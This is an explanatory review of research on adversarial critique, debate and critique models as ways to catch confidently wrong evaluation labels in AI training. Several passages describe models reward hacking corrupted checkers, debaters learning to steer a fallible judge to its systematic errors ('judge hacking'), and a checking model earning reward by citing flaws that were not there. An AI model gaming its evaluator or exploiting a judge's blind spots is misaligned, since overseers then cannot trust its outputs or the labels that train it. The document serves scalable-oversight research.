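# Whether adversarial critique can surface errors an evaluator is confident about

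## Confidently wrong labels and the kinds of critic proposed against them

Adversarial critique is the practice of asking a person or a model to find what is wrong with an answer, or with an earlier verdict on that answer. The person or model that judges whether an answer is right or good is the evaluator, and the recorded verdict is a label. AI developers are interested in adversarial critique because they train and test their systems on these labels. Evaluators can ask for help when they feel unsure, but sometimes they are wrong and feel certain, and then nobody checks the label. A critic who attacks the answer regardless of the evaluator's confidence might expose such mistakes.

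### How labels train a model

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then use labels to shape how it answers. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a sample of the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. In a newer variant, an AI judge supplies the reward, so no person has to read each answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) think this variant could come to dominate training on tasks that have no answer key. For mathematics and programming, a checking program can often supply the reward instead.

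A wrong label enters training in the same way as a right one. Many training algorithms sample several answers to one question, give each a reward r, and compute for each an advantage

A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in that group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a model gives four answers, one right and three wrong, and the evaluator passes the right one and, by mistake, one of the wrong ones. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation. The right answer and the wrongly passed one both get an advantage of +1, and training reinforces them with equal weight.

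How much harm wrong labels do depends on the pattern of the mistakes. In an artificial set-up, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on sums of decimal numbers while corrupting the checker in controlled ways. Moderate random errors slowed learning but left the final result about the same. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", progress stalled at a mediocre level. When the keyword was "python", true accuracy fell to near zero because the models learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number. The results differ because a model in training can learn to exploit an error the evaluator makes consistently, which is called reward hacking, but can't exploit a random one.

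Wrong labels do harm even when the model does not exploit them. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports a case in which the wrong reference answers came from the model's own errors. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when a tenth of the answers were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The worry about human raters is older. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) write in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training on their ratings yields models that merely sound truthful.

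### Errors that confidence does not flag

If a grader marks a proof correct but puts the chance that the mark is right at only 55%, the developer can have the proof checked again. Developers commonly accept every label above a confidence threshold and send the rest to an expert or a stronger model. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with a cheap, fast judge called JEV, sending the cases below the threshold to the much more expensive GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs of answers, the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the fee.

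A *confident error* is a wrong label that the evaluator holds with high confidence and so does not flag. It gets through the filter because the filter uses only the evaluator's own confidence. Raising the threshold catches some of these errors but also sends many more correct labels to the expert, and an error held at full confidence passes any threshold that lets any label through. Confident errors are also likely to be consistent and learnable, because an evaluator who is sure for a bad reason will probably be sure again when the same reason turns up.

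Confidently wrong labels are not rare. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI rater that checks the factual accuracy of sentences, and sent its low-confidence ratings to people. They measured confidence as the share of the rater's repeated attempts that agreed with the majority, so an error it made every time got the same confidence as a consistently correct answer. Of 1,918 sentences, 280 fell at or below the confidence threshold. The rater was right on 87.7% of all the sentences and 60.5% of those 280, which implies about 236 errors in total, including about 125 above the threshold, where no person would see them. Even if people had rated the 280 sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only about 93.5%.

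Stronger judges have the same problem. Li and colleagues measured the share of each judge's errors that came with a stated confidence of 0.9 or more. It was 41% for GPT-6 and 53% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on one benchmark of paired answers, and 25% and 68%, respectively, on a harder one. (A few of these "errors" may be correct verdicts, because the benchmarks' labels contain some mistakes.) Even a perfectly calibrated evaluator, whose stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, is wrong one time in twenty when it is 95% sure. People also make confident errors. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), laypeople judged whether photographs were real or AI-generated, and their accuracy rose with their confidence but reached only 82% at the top of the scale.

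In some tasks, a judge's confidence carries almost no information about whether it is right. Li and colleagues asked three judges whether free-form responses contained fabricated claims, without giving them reference text. The judges agreed with the human labels 54% to 56% of the time, close to chance, but their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) describes a judge whose stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100 and did not track its error at all. Asking another model for a plain second verdict may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), other language models repeated a fast judge's most confident wrong answers in 96% of their verdicts. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%.

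### Critics that do not wait for doubt

A small example shows what a critic might add. It is true that if 12 divides m², then 6 divides m, for any whole number m. Suppose someone offers this proof: 12 divides m × m, so 12 must divide one of the factors; both factors are m, so 12 divides m, and therefore 6 does too. The proof is faulty because the rule that a divisor of a product must divide one of the factors holds for prime numbers, and 12 is not prime. When m = 6, for example, 12 divides m², which is 36, but does not divide m. A grader who remembers the rule but forgets its condition sees a true conclusion, a familiar lemma and tidy steps, and marks the proof "correct" with 97% confidence.

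Real proofs are longer, but AI graders make recognisable mistakes on them. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examined an automatic grader that overscored proofs by more than one point in 10.8% of cases. It often treated a false general claim on which the whole proof depended as a missing justification, and awarded partial credit. To test graders on such faults, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted subtle errors, including lemmas applied without justification, in correct solutions to Olympiad problems (*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, 2026).

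Developers could use three kinds of critic to check the proof about 12. A *critique model* is a language model trained or prompted to write out the flaws in an answer. The best-known example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI built to review code and which is described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). It receives a question and an answer, quotes passages from the answer and comments on each. To train it, contractors inserted bugs into working code and recorded them, so that the people who later rated the critiques knew which bugs a good critique should find. Given the proof above, such a model should quote the step from m × m to m and object to it.

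McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless", which comes close to testing it on confident errors. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases found a flaw that substantially lowered the rating. When a second rater checked "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

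A *red-team reviewer* is a person or model, separate from both the author and the evaluator, assigned to attack a verdict or a piece of work. In the example, the reviewer would receive the proof and its grade, "correct," and try to overturn the grade. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, ran an AI system in this kind of role on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI and found mistakes in every one.

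The simplest arrangement is *self-critique*, in which the model that wrote the proof searches it for flaws. But whatever led the model to misapply the rule may also lead it to approve the step on a second reading. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report something like this in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. When they asked their proof-writing model to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even where a separate checking model easily found flaws.

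### Debate and consultancy

Much of the evidence on critics comes from experiments in which models argue before a judge, who is the evaluator. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed *debate* as a way to train AI systems. In this zero-sum game, two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

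"AI safety via debate" gives an example with a confident judge. Two debaters advise on a holiday, one for Alaska and the other for Bali, and the judge thinks Bali is obviously better. The first debater then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, even if the judge feels certain before then. Kenton and colleagues use a shorter form, in which one model writes a solution, a second argues that the solution is wrong, and a weaker model judges between them. If the solver receives a reward of r, the critic receives 1 − r, so the critic gains by convincing the judge that the solution is wrong even when it is right.

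Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which the judge talks to a single, unopposed adviser who has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, where a person also faces one persuasive source that may be unreliable. In their experiment with human debaters and human judges, the judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes later experiments in which judges agreed more with stronger consultants and so became less accurate. However, an average gain from debate may not extend to judges who are already sure. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that judges who began with lower confidence benefited more.

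### From a critique to a corrected label

A critique corrects a label only if the critic notices the error and states it, and the evaluator accepts the criticism. Each step can fail separately. A critic may read the proof about 12 and see nothing wrong. It may sense a weakness but write only that the argument lacks rigour, which gives the grader nothing to check, whereas the grader could check "try m = 6" in seconds. It may also reach the right verdict for an invented reason. Shao and colleagues noticed that their checking model could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score while citing flaws that were not there. They trained a second model to check the criticisms, and the average quality score of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

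One result suggests that the last step, acceptance, may be easier than the first. Nie and colleagues compared how well one model separated valid from invalid solutions when it judged the whole solution with how well it judged a specific proposed error. It scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on proposed errors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the model had no earlier verdict of its own to defend when it judged each proposed error.

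Critics also object to correct work. In a sound proof of the same statement, 2 and 3 both divide m², and since both are prime, both divide m, and therefore 6 does. A critic might reply that divisibility by two numbers does not guarantee divisibility by their product, since 4 and 6 both divide 12 but 24 does not. The counterexample is true but irrelevant, because 2 and 3 have no common factor. This is a *false objection*, and a grader who accepts it changes a correct label to an incorrect one. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques making more claims caught more bugs but also reported more that did not exist, so a developer cannot easily catch more bugs without also getting more false reports.

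Whether a critic improves the labels overall depends on the balance. Let e be the evaluator's error rate, d the share of errors that the critic raises, and a the share of those sound critiques that the evaluator accepts. Let f be the rate of false objections on correct labels, and h the share of those that the evaluator accepts. The net change in accuracy is then

e·d·a − (1 − e)·f·h

The first term counts wrong labels corrected, and the second counts correct labels made wrong. If e = 0.10, d = 0.7, a = 0.5, f = 0.1 and h = 0.3, the evaluator gets 100 of 1,000 labels wrong. The critic objects to 70 of these and the evaluator accepts 35 of the objections, which raises accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. The critic also objects to 90 of the 900 correct labels and the evaluator accepts 27 of those objections, which lowers accuracy by 2.7 points. The net gain is 0.8 points. These numbers are illustrative,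 and the formula makes the simplifying assumptions that a label is either right or wrong and that accepting a critique reverses it.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived an equivalent identity for models that recheck their own answers. New accuracy equals old accuracy times the chance of keeping a right answer (1 − f·h in the notation above), plus the old error rate times the chance of fixing a wrong one (d·a). *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies the identity over repeated rounds with both chances held constant, and accuracy then approaches a ceiling. That ceiling is d·a / (d·a + f·h), or about 92.1% with the illustrative numbers. The real ceiling is probably lower, since the errors left after each round are those the critic has already failed to correct.

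Critique may gain less when the evaluator is confident. The critic may miss confident errors more often, if it has learned from similar material and finds the same things plausible, which would lower d. The evaluator may also dismiss sound critiques of these errors more often, which would lower a. If d fell to 0.5 and a to 0.4, with everything else unchanged, the net gain of 0.8 points would become a loss of 0.7. Errors are also scarcer among confident labels, so there are fewer to fix and more correct labels to spoil. GPT-6's error rate at confidence 0.9 or above was 3.5% on the easier of the two benchmarks that Li and colleagues used. At that rate, with f and h as before, a critic would have to lead the evaluator to correct 83% of the errors to break even. However, an evaluator who is sure of a correct label should also be harder to talk out of it, which would lower h. Whether critique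 helps therefore depends on how far d and a fall when the evaluator is sure and wrong, and on whether h falls too.

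## Three views of what critique can do for a confident evaluator

Researchers disagree about what critique can do when an evaluator is confident but wrong. Optimists expect a capable critic to notice most such errors and the evaluator to accept the criticism, because a flaw is easier to check once someone has pointed it out. Sceptics reply that the evaluator may be wrong about the point that would settle the dispute, and that a dishonest debater will learn to steer towards such points. Others think critique works only under certain conditions, which a developer can measure in advance. These views overlap. For example, Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate with two colleagues in 2018, has also written one of the clearest accounts of how it could fail.

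### The hopeful view

The argument starts from the premise that confirming an error can take less effort than finding it. A reviewer looking for a bug in a long program has to consider every line and how the lines interact, but may need to look in only one place to confirm a bug that a colleague has described. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) treat it as a key assumption that judging a critique is simpler than judging the answer itself.

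They also chose some test tasks for which the assumption clearly holds. In one, the question is a logical formula made of short clauses, and the answer is a list of true-or-false values that should satisfy all of them. With 50 clauses of three variables each, checking the whole answer means working through all 50, but if a critic names one clause that fails, the evaluator needs to look up only three values. Addition is similar. If a model gives 505,579 + 900,050 as 1,505,629 and a critic objects that the hundred-thousands digit should be 4, the evaluator can check that column without redoing the whole sum.

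This matters for confident errors because an evaluator's confidence is usually in the answer as a whole. The grader who was 97% sure of the proof about 12 had never considered whether it holds for m = 6. A good critique directs the evaluator to a smaller question, on which they may not yet have a settled opinion.

Optimists also point out that a critic can look for errors even when the evaluator has no doubts. In a zero-sum game, the critic has more incentive to look for errors the evaluator is confident about. If the evaluator would pass a wrong answer nine times in ten, a critic who fully exposes the error raises its own expected reward from 0.1 to 1. If the evaluator would pass the answer only half the time, the reward rises only from 0.5 to 1.

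The critic can also improve along with the model it criticises, whereas a fixed grader falls behind. Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely than rival remedies to keep working as models grow more capable, because the model being trained helps the judge. Saunders and colleagues trained one model both to answer and to criticise, and expected that if it "knew about" a mistake in one role, it would also recognise it in the other. Irving and colleagues suggested giving each debater access to the other's internal activations, which should make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily to refute. A model may also recognise that an answer is bad without being able to say why, as Saunders and colleagues concede, in which case the evaluator has nothing to check.

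The last part of the case is that lies are hard to defend. Irving and colleagues imagine two debaters who can see a photograph that the judge cannot. Alice says truthfully that it shows a cat, and Bob says it shows a dog. Alice points to a small rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob cannot admit there is an eye there, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie that fits his first two and the rest of the picture, while Alice needs only one inconsistency, which she can prove by revealing a single pixel.

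Irving and colleagues hope that if lying is harder than refuting a lie, each debater's best strategy will be to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They say it is an empirical question whether lying is harder in any particular setting.

### How a debate narrows a large question to a small one

Some questions are too large for any judge to check, even with a list of alleged flaws, because the judge may be unable to tell whether each flaw is real. Irving and colleagues use an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies questions by the computing resources they require, to show how debate could still settle such questions. They replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H, which reads a statement and outputs 1 for true or 0 for false. H runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question.

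Without help, H can answer only the questions in the class P. If a model may supply one piece of evidence, x, H only has to check x and can settle the questions in NP. One NP question is whether any list of values satisfies a given formula, since the model can supply a list and H can check it. If an opponent may then reply with an objection, y, H can settle whether there is an x that survives every possible y. Each further turn adds another layer to the questions H can settle.

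| Statements before the judge decides | When the answer is "yes" | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) = 1 | P |
| One | Some x gives H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| Two | Some x gives H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | Some x₀ exists such that, for every x₁, some x₂ exists, and so on, with H = 1 at the end | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. Irving and colleagues prove that for any question in PSPACE, there is a fast judge for which a debate between perfect players gives the right answer.

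A debate can be short because it follows only one path through the tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. In a small version of their example, Alice claims that there are four primes from 49 to 64, when there are three (53, 59 and 61). She must divide her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes.

1. Alice claims one prime from 49 to 56, which is true, and three from 57 to 64, where there are two. Bob disputes the second half.
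2. She claims two from 57 to 60 and one from 61 to 64. Bob disputes the first half.
3. She claims one from 57 to 58 and one from 59 to 60. Bob disputes the first half again.
4. She claims that 57 is prime and 58 is not. The judge finds that 57 = 3 × 19, and Alice loses.

Alice could have divided her numbers differently, but if her total is false, her claim about at least one half must be false too. Every split therefore leaves a false claim to dispute, until that claim concerns a single number. The judge only has to add small numbers and test one number at the end. Doubling the range adds one more split, so a dispute about the primes up to a billion would take about 30. The judge's initial confidence in Alice makes no difference, because Bob chooses which half to debate.

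Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, and their theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives conditions under which the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even with limited computing time. A dishonest debater may also split an easy question into sub-claims so hard that the opponent cannot find the false one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) try to solve this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

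### The doubtful view: one misjudged endpoint

The prime-counting debate works only if the judge is right about the last small claim. Suppose the judge is wrongly sure that 57 is prime. Bob still disputes the half containing the error every time, but at the end the judge rules for Alice. Bob had no better option, since Alice had described the other halves truthfully. The same mistake could also defeat an honest Alice. If she had correctly claimed three primes, Bob could have steered the debate down to 57 and won.

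This judge is right about 15 of the 16 numbers, so if the debate ended at a random number, the judge would get the last claim right 94% of the time. But the debaters choose where it ends, and a debater who knows about the judge's mistake can use it every time. The judge's confidence matters because a judge who had doubts about 57 could test it by division.

An optimist would give Bob one more turn to point out that 3 × 19 = 57. That should work in arithmetic, because the judge can multiply. It is less likely to work for a claim like "the control group in this study was adequate", because the reasons behind that claim are also matters of judgment, and whatever misled the judge about the claim may mislead them about the reasons too. Irving and colleagues raised this worry in 2018. If Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes, Bob's rebuttal may depend on premises that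 both debaters accept but the judge does not. They connected this with belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by one's prior beliefs instead of its logic.

Irving returned to the problem at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in the 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The post treats a debate as a tree with questions for a human at the ends of its branches. If the human makes random errors, asking repeatedly can average them out. If the errors are systematic, asking again produces the same wrong answer, so the debate has to reach its conclusion through different questions. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda lists many possible sources of systematic error, including limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots.

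A judge that is wrong on only a small fraction ε of questions can still be wrong in most debates, because training can change which questions the debaters put to it. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of the questions that people normally ask. If training teaches the debaters to end 60% of their debates on questions in that 1%, the judge will be wrong in at least 60% of debates. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters put to the judge, but that alone does not tell them how often the judge answers those questions correctly. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the ones that remain are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

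In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call this kind of exploitation *judge hacking*. They show, according to Carro and colleagues, that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. They also consider it crucial that judges hold up on the worst claims a debater can steer towards, not just on average claims.

The problem also arises in debates without a formal tree. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, observe that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. If length, technical language or something else unrelated to correctness sways the judge, training may reward debaters for supplying it. Even Kenton and colleagues, who are hopeful about debate, think judge hacking is probably the default outcome unless the rules restrict the players.

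### Proposed repairs

In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested improving the judging by taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, training them, or changing their instructions. They cited evidence that tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness can partly identify people with less belief bias. They also suggested that it may be enough to know which questions people cannot judge confidently, but this would not help with errors that judges are confident about.

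Voudouris, Witte and Akata propose juries made up of different kinds of judge. Suppose three judges vote on whether each number is prime, and each is wrong about one number: the first thinks 51 is prime, the second 57 and the third 63. No number then gets a majority of wrong votes, so Alice cannot find one on which a false claim would win. But if all three think 57 is prime, the vote does not correct the error, and adding judges who share the belief does not help. Carro and colleagues list questions the proposal leaves open, including how to use the jurors' confidence, how varied the jury should be, whether jurors should deliberate, and whether juries should mix people with AI models.

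The 2025 post proposes a different remedy, which lets Bob overrule the judge on some questions. He chooses which ones, up to a fraction ε of all questions, and may replace the judge's answer with his own whenever the debate reaches one of them. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive errors in an ε-fraction of the judge's answers.

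In the prime example, let ε be 1/16, so Bob may overrule the judge on one number. If Alice claims there are at least four primes, Bob overrules the judge on 57 and wins. She can still win with true claims that leave a margin, such as "at least three" or "at most five", even though the judge is mistaken about 57. But she could not establish the exact number even before a judge who makes no mistakes, because Bob could always change the count by one.

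Somebody still has to decide what counts as "all questions" under this rule, so the earlier difficulty remains. Bob's set may also be too large to write down. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* suggests asking a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff, about each question as it comes up. Cliff starts from the same state each time, which keeps its answers consistent, and checking a random sample of questions shows whether it overrules the judge too often. But Cliff may have to work out a lot before the debate begins.

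In the discussion under the post, a commenter asked how anyone could measure ε by experiment when many of the relevant questions have no answer key. Two suggestions in response were to pay larger teams of experts for more careful answers where possible, and to raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it a little, which would set ε for competitiveness rather than safety. The commenter also worried that Bob could use his whole allowance on the questions that bear on the claim under debate, since these may be a tiny fraction of all questions. Alice might then be unable to establish true claims.

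*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) restricts the kinds of argument Alice may use. Suppose she defends a statistical assumption by claiming that most papers in a field are correct and support it. If she says that 50 out of 99 do, a single bad paper overturns her conclusion. Under the new rules, Bob wins if he shows that her argument is this fragile.

If she says instead that two-thirds of the papers do, and her conclusion is false, then her claims about at least a sixth of all the papers must be false. If Bob picks at random one of the papers she counts in her favour, he has at least a one-in-four chance (1/6 divided by 2/3) of finding a false claim. These chances multiply when each sub-claim has to be split further. With three levels like this one, Bob has at least a 1-in-64 chance of catching the lie in each debate, and about 290 debates give him a 99% chance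 of catching it at least once. Checking every branch of a tree with 99 papers at each level would take about 970,000 judgments.

This restriction should also limit the damage from a few misjudged endpoints. An honest Alice can concede some papers that the judge misreads and still have a majority, while a few misreadings aren't enough to give a dishonest Alice a two-thirds majority. However, Li, Xun and colleagues model human judgment as a black box that the debaters can only query. They prove that the debate can find a sub-claim the judge will reject, but not that the judge is right to reject it. If the judge misreads a large share of the papers in the same direction, Alice can still win with a false conclusion.

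Another proposal, from *Can we trust the judge*, is to study the judges themselves. The paper suggests building known cognitive biases into the adversarial training of debaters. It also suggests using signal detection theory to measure a judge's ability to tell true claims from false ones separately from a general readiness to say "true".

### The conditional view

Some researchers have long suspected that debate works only with a good enough judge. In 2018, Irving and colleagues supposed that above some threshold of judging ability, the debaters' capability becomes the main limit. They left open whether people are above that threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, credits a 2019 paper by Irving and Amanda Askell with the idea that debate usefully amplifies judges only once the judges reach a minimum level of capability.

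Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, argue that critique helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treats the critic's statements as claims to verify rather than testimony to summarise. They measure the critic's advantage with macro-F1, which averages performance on right answers and on wrong answers, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. A developer could test both conditions before relying on a critic.

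In the previous section's illustrative example, a critic objected to 70 of 100 wrong labels and 90 of 900 correct ones. An evaluator who accepted every objection would fix 70 labels and spoil 90, while one who dismissed them all would gain nothing. To benefit from the critique, the evaluator has to check the objections and accept the sound ones more often than the false ones.

If 3.5% of the labels are wrong, as with GPT-6's confident labels in the previous section, about one objection in five is sound. A confident evaluator therefore has some reason to distrust a bare claim that a label is wrong, so the critic needs to supply something the evaluator can check.

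The critic may not need to be better than the evaluator overall. In that example, the critic was right about 880 of the 1,000 labels (70 wrong ones and 810 correct ones) and the evaluator was right about 900, yet accuracy still rose. A critic that makes more mistakes than the evaluator can help as long as it makes different ones and the evaluator can tell which objections are sound. The gap between critic and evaluator may still be a good practical guide. Elasky and colleagues, who tested five pairs of models, present it as a hypothesis.

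They also argue that approving a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, because approval teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejection only withholds a reward. If so, a developer could tolerate some false objections in exchange for catching more errors. But the difference in harm is probably smaller in the training method described in the previous section, which compares several answers to the same question. If the judge rejects a right answer and passes another in the group, the right answer gets a below-average reward, and training then makes that answer less likely.

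### The questions that divide the three views

The disagreement comes down to questions that experiments can address:

- When an evaluator is sure of a wrong label, how often does a critic find the error and describe it precisely enough to check?
- Do critics tend to overlook the same errors as the evaluators whose work they examine?
- Can a model find errors in its own answer that it did not notice while writing it?
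- Do confident evaluators accept sound critiques of their wrong verdicts more often than they accept false objections to their right ones?
- Does critique still improve the labels when the evaluator cannot check it?
- When training rewards models for convincing a fallible judge, do they learn to expose the judge's errors or to exploit them?

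## Whether critics find errors that evaluators miss: tests with known errors

To measure how often a critic notices errors, researchers need to know where the errors are, so they usually plant them in a summary, a program or a scientific paper and count how often the critic points them out. This estimates d in the first section's formula, the share of errors that a critic raises. Critics in these tests often find errors that people have missed. But the detection rates vary widely with how the researchers made the errors, and few of the tests recorded how sure anyone was.

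### Misleading summaries

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues asked contractors to read passages of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words and list the flaws in a short summary of one aspect of each passage. A model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote the rest. These people wrote some honestly and made others deliberately misleading, each with a serious flaw that a reader would take a long time to notice, such as contradicting a detail buried in the text or omitting an important point. The writers recorded these flaws, so the researchers knew what a good critic should find.

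Six contractors worked on each question. For each of the three kinds of summary, one contractor worked alone and another saw up to eight critiques written by the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Those who saw critiques listed about 50% more flaws. They might simply have adopted whatever the model suggested, so Saunders and colleagues asked the people who wrote the misleading summaries to check the lists. Contractors found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The summary writers judged 71% of the listed flaws valid when contractors had help and 73% when they did not, so the extra flaws were about as likely to be valid as the rest. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but contractors with help also reported more major and critical ones.

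Contractors who saw critiques also rated the summaries lower. Those working alone found something wrong with 54% of the model's own summaries and gave them an average of 5.6 out of 7, while those with critiques found something wrong with 78% and gave an average of 4.9. These were different groups of people, and nobody changed a verdict they had already given. The experiment also didn't test the model working alone, although in a separate comparison people found its critiques helpful much less often than human ones. Even with critiques, contractors missed more than half of the planted flaws.

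### Bugs in code

The test of CriticGPT two years later used harder material. McAleese and colleagues asked the contractors who inserted bugs to confirm that an existing critic model missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. The human reviewers in the comparison had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. They could run the code and look things up.

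CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did, as did ordinary ChatGPT when prompted to criticise the code. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that the reviewers made fewer comments. Some reviewers also didn't know the software library, and some bugs were very hard to spot. McAleese and colleagues believe better human reviewers exist. But these reviewers came from the pool that OpenAI used to produce its training data, so they are the right comparison for anyone worried about training labels.

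CriticGPT also reported trivial problems and non-existent bugs much more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues therefore tried teams, in which a reviewer could delete, edit or add to CriticGPT's comments. Reviewers often deleted comments and less often added their own. On code with naturally occurring bugs, the teams' critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and much more comprehensive than those of people working alone. The teams made fewer false or trivial objections than CriticGPT, but more than people working alone. The reviewers helped mainly by removing bad objections and found hardly any bugs that the model had overlooked.

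### Recognising a flaw and explaining it

Saunders and colleagues also devised a way to measure the gap between a model's ability to recognise a bad answer and its ability to say what is wrong with it. A model writes two answers to the same question, and the researchers choose between them by two methods:

- They take the answer that the model itself rates as less likely to contain a flaw.
- They have the model write a critique of each answer, ask a person how serious and valid each critique is, and take the answer with the less damaging one.

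If the first method picks better answers, the model has information about their quality that its critiques do not convey. Saunders and colleagues found this gap for summaries and for the logical formulas described in the previous section, but the critiques did better for addition and multiple-choice reading questions. The gap for summaries did not shrink as the models grew.

They suggest that a gap could arise because a model might recognise a careless writer's style and guess that the summary contains a flaw, without knowing which. That guess would help in deciding which summaries to check again, but it would give an evaluator who is sure of the summary no reason to reconsider. However, the measurement relied on human raters to decide which summaries were better, and the same project had shown that they overlook flaws. The models had also learned only by imitating human critiques, so later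 training methods may have narrowed the gap.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested models on five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. A model first had to say whether a solution was correct and then, if it was flawed, identify the error that an expert had recorded. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but much worse at identifying the error.

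Human experts showed a similar difference. In one test, which used medical questions that GPT-4 mostly answered wrongly, a clinician correctly judged whether an answer was right 58% of the time, but identified the recorded error in only 34% of the flawed answers. Programmers who judged arguments about whether a piece of code worked were correct 92% of the time and identified the recorded error in 60% of the flawed arguments. Some of this difference probably arises because two experts can describe the same fault differently or object to different faults in the same answer.

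The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons, and programmers identified the recorded fault in only 26% of them. Recchia and colleagues examined common failures by hand and concluded that models find flaws more easily when the final answer is wrong. The faulty proof about 12 in the first section has a true conclusion, so it is the harder kind.

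### Errors planted in research papers

Since late 2025, several groups have planted errors in scientific papers and asked AI systems to review them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. His first set of errors was too easy to show differences between the systems, so he made subtler ones, partly by deleting text. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30.

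All the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in papers from eight fields, including genomics, econometrics and pure mathematics. The best system caught 71.6% of the planted errors, and six models together caught 83.3%. Different critics therefore miss partly different errors. A later section covers the errors they miss in common.

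The seven errors that no system caught in Litvak's test were all omissions. For instance, he had removed from one paper the statements about preregistration, in which researchers commit to their analysis in advance, and the assurance that the authors had reported every measure and every exclusion of data. Without these, a careful reviewer would ask whether the authors had run many analyses and published only those that worked.

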